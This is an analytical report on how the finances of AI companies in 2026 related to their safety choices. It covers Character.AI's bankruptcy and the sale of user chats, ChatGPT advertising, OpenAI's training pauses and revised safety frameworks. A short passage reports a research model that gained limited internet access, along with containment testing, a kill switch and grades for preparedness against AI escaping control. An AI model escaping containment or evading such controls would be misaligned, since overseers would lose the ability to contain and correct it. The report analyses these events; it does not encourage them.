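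Adams also told the court that the app had about 12 million active users a month, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it. The average user may therefore have had as much as 60 hours of conversation a month. Dividing the totals by the number of users gives about 44 cents of revenue and 58 cents of computing costs per user per month.

While subscriptions were the only income, an extra hour of chat by someone who never paid only lost the company money. Advertising made aggressive monetisation more of a worry, because it gave the company a reason to keep such users chatting, and people who confide in a chatbot may find it hard to stop. But advertising covered only about a third of the computing bill, so the extra hour probably still lost money unless it persuaded the user to subscribe. The temptation to keep people talking would have grown as computing got cheaper. It could also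 be stronger in chatbots whose advertising pays better, possibly including ChatGPT.

### The safety record beside the finances

| Date | Money | Safety and legal action |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Valuation of over $1 billion, no revenue | Company markets the app as safe from age 13 |
| August–October 2024 | Google pays $2.7 billion and rehires the founders | Megan Garcia sues over the death of her 14-year-old son |
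| January 2025 | About $100 million in cash after the Google deal, by one account | Texas is investigating the company's treatment of minors |
| Mid-2025 | Advertising begins | Lawsuits continue |
| October 2025 | Advertising revenue is growing | Company starts removing under-18s from open-ended chats |
| 2026, before the bankruptcy | In-app purchases, new advertising deal, monthly revenue of $5.3 million | Company announces more monitoring and more help for users who mention self-harm |
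| October 2026 | Bankruptcy on the 12th | On the 14th, states ask for safety and privacy terms in any sale |

Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it, but a judge let the case go ahead, Futurism reports. The parties later settled, and other families brought similar cases.

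Kentucky sued the company and its founders. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a later filing in which dozens of states told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. No court has ruled on these accusations, and a settlement doesn't show who was right.

The company's biggest change came in late 2025, when over several months it restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18, the kind of conversation at the centre of the lawsuits. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company's claim that these steps were in many respects "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 Character.AI added more measures, including stronger monitoring of conversations and a way for users to block one another.

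It is unclear how much the limits reduced use. AINews reported 20 million monthly users in 2025, and Adams reported 12 million a year or so later, a fall of 40%. But the states still cited more than 20 million in October 2026, and Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether his figure dated from before or after the limits. Adults may also have left because the product got worse. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) argues that the company degraded its app to save money.

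Subscription and advertising revenue both reached their highest recorded level in August 2026, after the company had shut minors out of open-ended chats. Revenue might have grown faster without this restriction, since advertisers pay for attention and teenagers had used the app heavily. But Adams wrote that the company had struggled to make a profit "at all times", so protecting children did not move it from profit to loss.

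### Which came first

A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the harm Garcia alleged. Her son died before the company began selling advertising or moving to cheaper models, and the company had always marketed the app as suitable for 13-year-olds. Its founders had left Google partly to release chatbots sooner than Google wanted, so they were willing to take risks before the company had any financial trouble.

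However, the company was not rich in 2024. Its computing bill that year, about $166 million, was larger than the whole $150 million funding round. Without the Google deal it might have run out of money much earlier, and managers who knew this could have put off work on safeguards. Nothing in the public record shows that they did. Only internal budgets and messages could resolve the question, and the lawsuits that might have made them public at trial have tended to end in settlements or are now caught up in the bankruptcy.

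After 2024 the company became more careful with children while its finances remained poor, the opposite of what we would expect if financial trouble simply led companies to cut safety. This was probably because courts and regulators were watching closely, and another death would have been a disaster for a company trying to sell itself or raise money. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company was discussing both options with bankers and possible buyers.

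The shortage may still have affected safety. The company cut staff and changed the models behind its characters, and either step could have weakened safeguards that outsiders never see. It did not publish what it spent on safety. A company can close a feature to children at little cost while spending less on reviewing conversations with vulnerable adults.

The opposite explanation, that weak safeguards led to lawsuits which then used up the money, is partly right. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes a company statement blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But legal costs explain at most about half of the $8–9 million monthly loss, and probably a good deal less. According to the company's accounts, computing and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while monthly revenue was never more than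 $5.3 million. The company would therefore have lost more than $4 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, marketing or anything else.

The lawsuits may have done more damage by putting off investors. Koebler argues that the main difference between Character.AI and OpenAI or Anthropic is that OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising money, and according to Rijo's account of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. If so, the company ran short of funding largely because of its safety record. But investors had other reasons to hesitate, because the founders had left and the company no longer built its own models.

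Both problems also came from the long, intimate conversations the product encouraged. People who talk to a character for two hours a day generate a large computing bill, and most of them don't pay. In December 2024 the app had about 139,000 paying subscribers, less than 1% of the 20 million monthly users it reportedly had the next year. The families blamed the same kind of conversations for their children's deaths. A company that sells coding help can also lose money on heavy users, but they are less likely to become emotionally dependent on the product.

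This third explanation fits the dates best. The founders built an app around attachment before money was tight, the app lost money throughout, and the lawsuits then made it harder to find someone to cover the losses. The shortage of money pushed the company towards advertising and cheaper models, but its treatment of minors improved under outside pressure. That pressure was possible partly because Garcia knew which app her son had used and could read his conversations.

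### What bankruptcy does to people with claims

The company filed under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law to keep running while it looked for a buyer. The filing freezes most lawsuits and attempts to seize its property. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, adds that business partners can't end their contracts just because the company has filed. The company also asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million it owed essential suppliers, including cloud and safety vendors. Bankruptcy seems to have relieved the pressure on airlines, and it can similarly protect some safety spending here, at least while the app needs those services to keep its value for a buyer.

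The law also sets the order of payment. Lenders with collateral collect from it first. Next come the lawyers and advisers running the case, followed by certain wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors share what remains, and owners get anything left after that. People who sue over an injury usually rank with ordinary creditors, such as unpaid suppliers.

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid included $24.7 million in cash. Disney's $20 million brings the total to at most about $45 million, roughly what the company lost in five months. Apart from any insurance, that is the most that all the claimants together can recover from the company, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem. Families can still pursue other defendants who have money, as Garcia did when she sued Google.

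The buyer doesn't inherit these debts. According to the court notice posted in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, as far as the law allows. Without that protection, bidders would offer less or stay away, and creditors would receive less. But the protection also lets the new owner run the same app without paying for what its chatbots did before the sale.

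Users are treated worse than creditors. The company told the court that it did not consider its roughly 163 million past and present users to be creditors, so it planned to inform them through its blog and the app. It said that emailing them would be too expensive. Someone who had stopped using the app in 2024 could easily have missed the news that their conversations were for sale.

### The sale of the conversations

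Private conversations are valuable to whoever runs the app, because users want their characters to remember them. The conversations could also be valuable for training AI models or targeting advertisements. The managers of an insolvent company are under pressure to get the best price for everything it owns, including data its users thought they were sharing in confidence. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recalls a test by consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them.

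American bankruptcy law gives users some protection. A company whose privacy policy forbids passing on personal data needs a court's approval to sell it, which the court may give after an independent ombudsman has reviewed the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information.

In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sought stronger terms, asking for nine conditions on any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of them. In late November, 42 attorneys general formally opposed the sale. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale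 covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, with no safeguards for the people concerned.

According to the attorneys general, the data linked each chat to the user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Risk scores can help a company notice that someone is in danger, but they could also give a careless or unscrupulous buyer a list of vulnerable people. Safety monitoring can therefore create a new danger if the company fails, which is a reason to decide in advance who may keep such records and for how long.

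At the end of November the company had a $10 million deal with a buyer that had been set up only a day before it bid. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The auction on 1 December raised the price to more than $32 million, and the company announced that the winner would not get under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. The company didn't give a reason for this exclusion, but the states' objection is the most likely one.

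The exclusion leaves some gaps. A child who gave a false age when signing up would count as an adult, and the announcement does not make clear what happens to messages that a 19-year-old user wrote at 16. About 19 million American accounts registered to adults would still go to the buyer. The company insists that this is not a sale to a data broker, because the buyer will keep the app running and existing users will keep their chat histories.

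The AI models are also part of the sale, and the company can't remove the influence of a child's data from a model as easily as it can leave an account out of a database. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had a right to the data it used. But an app losing millions of dollars a month may not survive a long inquiry. If it shut down, creditors would get less, though users might prefer to see the app close and their chats deleted.

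A sale can include stricter terms. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a research institute won its customers' DNA data with a $305 million bid and accepted new limits on its use, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports. They outbid their nearest rival by almost $50 million, so in that case the limits did not stop creditors from getting the highest price.

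Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. An investment fund called Octave Fund I formed the company in November 2026 and owns all of it (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). If the company has few assets besides the app, someone who wins a lawsuit against it could recover little more than the app. It will also have to cut costs or raise revenue quickly, because in August 2026 the business it is buying was losing close to the value of its cash bid, or more, each quarter. That pressure may lead it to break a promise made in a press release, but a condition in the court's order would be much harder to drop.

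## OpenAI's advertising business and its fundraising shortfall in 2026

OpenAI earns hundreds of times as much as Character.AI did, but in autumn 2026 it also failed to raise the money it had planned. That year it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT and twice stopped part of its model training over safety. The dates of these decisions are public, so we can check whether OpenAI became less careful as money became harder to raise.

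| 2026 | Money | Advertising | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $110 billion of new investment (27th) | Test begins in the US (9th) | |
| March–June | Round reaches $122 billion; confidential filing for a share offering | Self-service buying; ads for logged-out users in the US | |
| August | | Nine countries, then over 40; run rate of $1 billion | Two-week pause of some reinforcement learning |
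| September | No listing in 2026; company seeks $30 billion | Over 60 countries; tests of sponsored agents | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models (from the 20th) |
| October | Target falls to $20 billion | 89 countries | Pause ends (1st) |
| November | $11 billion arrives | Run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday | OpenAI publishes new controls |
| December | Round still open | | |

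### From $110 billion to $11 billion

OpenAI attracted investors easily in February. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The investment valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing, so their deals were partly circular. By March about two dozen more investors had joined and the total had reached $122 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

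The Information reported in early December that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $122 billion would last 32 months if investors paid it all at once, while $11 billion would last three. A year earlier, the company had expected to use $115 billion in total by the end of 2029, according to Computer Weekly's *Engagement-based advertising models are coming for AI*. By July it had also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a count that Deutscher cites.

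In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to $20 billion, according to a *Financial Times* account relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their offers as AI shares fell, and that by the end of October the company had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November.

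OpenAI struggled to raise the rest. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy client had shown any interest, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time but that the round was still open on 6 December. It didn't help that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, while Anthropic's was about $567 million.

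This funding squeeze was mild. The reduced valuation was still almost 50% higher than February's, and OpenAI could probably have raised the full $30 billion by selling its shares at a lower price. At February's price, new investors would have received less than 4% of the company, compared with about 2% at the price OpenAI first asked. It apparently preferred raising less money to accepting a lower price just before a stock market listing. A company about to run out of cash would not have had that choice.

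The shortfall may also have changed who has influence over OpenAI. Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. But developers also take money from such investors even when they have plenty of other offers. Computer Weekly quotes a message to staff from July 2025, long before the market fell, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended seeking money from the Emirates and Qatar.

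Customers, meanwhile, were buying more. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its run rate had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter, and that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. Investors were hesitating while demand grew, which is the worse combination for safety if the evidence from metal mines also applies to AI developers.

### The postponed share offering

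A stock market listing could have raised far more than a private round. Anthropic's listing raised more than $100 billion in November. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but on 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that it would not happen in 2026. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, because of "everything happening with safety". Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that this was the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay.

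*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". He argued that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that don't obviously serve its shareholders, and said this was also why it has a complicated structure, in which a nonprofit appoints the commercial company's directors. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked websites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. Altman had also told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work.

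However, safety can't explain the original delay. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) points out that the listing had been planned for 2027 for months, while the company's explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma adds that a top consideration for OpenAI at the time was that SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled after its listing.

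Safety may still have become a reason not to bring the listing date forward. But within about a week of the interview, OpenAI was in early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. The company was still trying to raise money, so the delay is weak evidence that it put safety before money. By December, it expected to list in the first half of 2027.

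### How ChatGPT's advertising works

The test that began on 9 February covered logged-in American adults who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's ad system separately matches submitted ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. If several advertisers fit, the most relevant one comes first. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit, labelled and visibly separated from the answer.

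OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence answers and will not see anyone's chats, history or personal details. Advertisers get totals, such as how many people clicked. Users can turn off personalisation, delete the data the ad system holds on them, pay for a plan without ads, or accept fewer daily messages on the free plan in return for no ads. In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) added that the company never sells customer data.

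OpenAI also said that it would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or beside sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. These two promises are weaker than those about independent answers, private conversations and user control, which OpenAI said "will always remain true". It introduced the limits on children and sensitive subjects with the words "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Two of its August announcements repeat the promises about answers and privacy without mentioning children or sensitive subjects. OpenAI has not necessarily dropped these limits, but its wording leaves it room to do so.

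OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers also protects users less than they might assume, because OpenAI itself uses the conversations to choose ads. An advertiser can still learn something from a click. For example, a user who clicks on an ad for divorce lawyers was probably talking about a marriage.

OpenAI has expanded its advertising system since February. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in. OpenAI has no account from which to judge these people's ages, so its promise about minors is harder to keep for them. At first, advertisers could pay only for how often an ad appeared. Later they could pay per click, and then have the system aim for purchases. To do this, OpenAI needs to know who buys something after seeing an ad, so it offers advertisers a pixel, which is code that reports purchases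 on their websites to OpenAI.

Advertisers can also use "custom audiences", which usually means giving the platform a list of people to reach. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Custom audiences may be compatible with that promise, depending on how small a group OpenAI lets an advertiser choose.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put the run rate of advertising at $1 billion and said the company would explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with users. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Reuters story carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). A label can separate an ad from an answer when the ad is a box under the text, but if the advertiser's own agent talks to the user, the whole conversation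 is an ad, and the user may find it harder to remember whose interests the agent serves.

### Would OpenAI keep its promises?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the February test began and gave her reasons in a *New York Times* essay. She didn't think advertising was immoral, and she expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but she worried that later versions wouldn't. She argued that a company that depends on advertising revenue has a strong incentive to override its own rules, and she pointed to Facebook's early promises about users' control of their data. She thought the danger was greater for ChatGPT because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no hidden agenda.

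She proposed ways to weaken that incentive or keep it in check. Profits from business customers could pay for free users' access. If OpenAI did run ads, it could go beyond a promise in a blog post by giving an independent body binding powers to oversee its use of personal data, or by putting the data under the control of a trust with a legal duty to users.

OpenAI argues that free users cost a lot to serve, and that ads let people who can't pay use better models. On the risk that it will break its promises, it cites its measures of users' trust. It said in March that the ads had not affected these measures, and in August that they remained strong. Neither statement gives figures or explains how OpenAI measures trust. Both also concern the early period of advertising, when Hitzig herself expected OpenAI to follow its rules.

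OpenAI's better argument is that breaking the rules would currently be bad business. Its annual revenue run rate is about $50 billion, including about $3 billion from advertising. A change that raised advertising revenue by 10% would bring in $0.3 billion a year, but if it drove away 1% of other revenue, it would cost $0.47 billion. If advertising made up half of the same total, however, the 10% gain would be worth $2.5 billion and the 1% loss only $0.25 billion. OpenAI's restraint in the first year is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it depended on ads.

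Advertising could also change ChatGPT without OpenAI breaking the letter of its promise. Asad Awan, who runs the company's advertising business, said that paid placements have no bearing on how ChatGPT's core model works, according to Quartz (2026). That rules out an advertiser paying for a recommendation, but does not clearly rule out training future models to keep people chatting or to bring up subjects that attract advertisers. Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against manipulative technology, warned in Computer Weekly that AI advertising could steer conversations towards or away from topics and subtly change their tone.

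None of OpenAI's announcements cites an outside test of whether ads affect answers, but researchers could run one because ads reached different countries at different times. They could ask the same shopping questions in a European country before and after the August launch, and compare any change in the answers with the change in a country that didn't have ads yet. If advertisers' products became more common in answers only where ads had launched, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's promise that ads don't affect answers. This test would miss a change that OpenAI made to its models everywhere at once. To detect that, an auditor would need to see what the company rewards its models for in training.

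### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic took the opposite position a few days before ChatGPT's first ads appeared. In a post called *Claude is a space to think*, it said that Claude would not carry sponsored links, let advertisers influence its answers, or mention products for money. Much like Hitzig, it argued that advertising would give the company a reason to make people use Claude for longer, even though the most useful conversation is sometimes short.

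Anthropic has probably kept its pledge against advertising. Reports from autumn 2026 that compare the two companies' revenue and losses mention no advertising at Anthropic, and a reversal would have been widely reported. But the pledge is not binding. Anthropic said in the post announcing it that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the policy.

Keeping the promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, while ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. Each company's policy follows from what it sells, so the policies are weak evidence of how either company would behave under pressure. Anthropic has not yet had to keep the promise while short of money.

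### The pauses in training

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. The company suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that score well.

The September pause affected more of OpenAI's work. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes it made. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection. It has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the systems that contain them, so that staff can close the gaps. A central system can also cut off a training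 job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass one review before employees outside research can use it and another before the public can. These rules cost money, mostly through delay. Models that can't practise on live websites need realistic copies of them, and containment tests use chips that could be serving customers.

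OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If the 11-day pause in training in September delayed all of that growth by 11 days, the company would lose roughly $2 billion of revenue in 2027. The pause probably cost less than that, because much of the growth will come from existing models, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It still cost a lot more than a small safety team would.

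But the company had good selfish reasons to stop. It had just lost control of a model in a small way, and a worse repeat could have frightened off customers and investors while the company was asking for $30 billion. The worry is mainly that a funding squeeze would lead developers to cut precautions whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice, and they would probably notice if a company didn't pause after an accident. The new reviews are better evidence of caution because they apply even when nothing has gone wrong.

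### Signs of cuts

Some evidence from 2026 points the other way. The newsletter Platformer reported that in February OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, six or seven people who worked on keeping the company to its stated mission, and moved them to other roles. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. It saved little money because the team was small and its members stayed at the company.

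That month *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had dismissed a product policy executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If her objection played a part, the dismissal would be an example of a company putting a risky product ahead of caution. But OpenAI dismissed her just before the largest investment in its history, so a shortage of money would be an unlikely reason.

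Weak security would be another sign of underspending. In early December, EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) appeared alongside a report that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels, leaving them highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Anthropic scored about the same as OpenAI despite having just raised more than $100 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak security.

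None of this reveals whether OpenAI's safety spending rose or fell after October.

### Did the shortage of money change anything?

OpenAI began showing ads 18 days before it announced $110 billion of new investment. A deal of that size takes longer than 18 days to arrange, so the company must have known that a lot of money was coming. Computer Weekly had predicted in 2025 that technology companies would turn to advertising to offset a possible fall in investment, but OpenAI introduced ads without waiting for one. Meta did the same when it put ads in WhatsApp in June 2025, although it was already hugely profitable.

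Investment can grow faster than income. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company's growth had slowed in the first half of 2026, according to Deutscher. OpenAI may also have wanted to show investors a new source of revenue while it was negotiating with them. Financial pressure therefore probably contributed to the decision to sell ads. That pressure came from the permanent gap between what free users cost and what they bring in, and the large investments in February did not remove it.

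The expansion abroad also started before the shortfall. OpenAI had ads in nine countries in mid-August and in 89 by 21 October, according to its announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but also says that OpenAI added 26 countries to an earlier 63, which makes 89.) The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. OpenAI was already planning these launches when investors began reducing their offers. Reuters linked the expansion to a possible stock market listing, and The Information linked it to the cost of AI. Both pressures existed before October.

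Advertising is also too small to replace the missing investment. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that annualized advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping. EconoTimes cautions that the figure may reflect a seasonal peak. Even if that rate lasts, it would bring in $250 million a month, about 7% of the cash OpenAI is using up. At that rate, it would take more than three years to bring in the $10 billion by which the company cut its fundraising target.

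That gap is a reason to expect OpenAI to monetise ChatGPT more aggressively later. At the December rate, ads bring in about 23 cents a month for each weekly user who doesn't pay. Character.AI earned about 21 cents per monthly user from people who spent around two hours a day on its app. ChatGPT users almost certainly spend much less time than that on average, so OpenAI earns more per hour of conversation than Character.AI did. To get several times as much revenue from the same people, OpenAI will have to show them more ads, target the ads more closely, keep people chatting for longer or find formats that pay better, such as sponsored agents.

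The September pause is only a partial counterexample. OpenAI was seeking money at the time, but it was asking for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and did not yet know that investors would refuse. AI shares were still near their peak, and the Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, five days after the pause ended. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept an expensive delay in the middle of a funding round, but OpenAI might behave differently when it knows that it will fall short.

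OpenAI described its new controls in November, after it had cut its target, which suggests it was still willing to commit publicly to slower releases. But Anthropic, which had far more new money, was also becoming more cautious. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model until at least January 2027. That summer's incidents and the political reaction to them probably explain both companies' caution better than their finances do.

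The harder test will come before OpenAI's listing in 2027, when investors will look at its most recent growth. OpenAI has told them to expect revenue to triple, but it is reportedly already behind its targets. If a model is nearly ready in the spring, releasing it would help the company catch up, and the new reviews could delay the release.

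## Safety commitments weakened while investment was plentiful

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. AI companies had little trouble finding investors at either time, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for these changes. Competition is the usual alternative explanation. A developer that pauses work to make a model safer may lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that carry on. If competition is the main cause, developers will weaken their commitments whether or not investment falls, and the effect of a fall will depend largely on how it changes the competition between them.

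### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recruited seven experts to grade each company on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control.

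| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

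The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies reversed their bans on military uses. They moved towards defence work during a boom, whereas Chatham House had expected a crash to push American AI companies in that direction.

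A secure income doesn't seem to guarantee a good grade. Google and Meta earn huge sums from advertising, yet both scored below OpenAI, which was losing money. But the grades are based mostly on what companies disclose, and readers can learn little from a company's published policies about how much it spends on safety.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. These four came last, and not answering may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concerns about advanced AI, so a less worried panel might have given higher grades. Readers can confirm that the pledges changed without trusting the panel, because the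 companies published both the old and the new versions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) matched each dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that its protections were good enough.

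Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If none were available, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was up to standard.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

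Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, depends much more on what rivals do than earlier versions did. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in two situations, but only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

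| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards fall short | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Restrict the model and pause training | Delay until it has a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Restrict the model and pause training | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
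| Some close rivals have weak safeguards | Restrict and pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception in the footnote | No promise to delay |

The third situation most resembles 2026, when several companies were building similarly capable models and none scored above a B- for its safety framework.

Anthropic also accepted new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve these reports. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of the company's directors. In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report, according to the policy's version history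 (Anthropic, 2026).

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. This makes its intentions clearer, but any company can consider pausing without a policy.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new policy. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for future models. Meeting the strictest security standard proposed by RAND, a research institute, would probably require help from national security agencies.

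The third reason explains why Anthropic could not promise to have these safeguards in time, but not why it could not promise to stop without them, since a company can stop training a model without anyone's help. Anthropic justifies not promising to stop by arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This may well be true, but it depends on how quickly rivals would fill the gap and on whether Anthropic is more careful than they are.

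Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Money was not obviously short. Anthropic's cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment three days after Anthropic's new policy took effect. Anthropic seems to have worried much more about falling behind, which could eventually drive away investors and customers, than about running out of cash.

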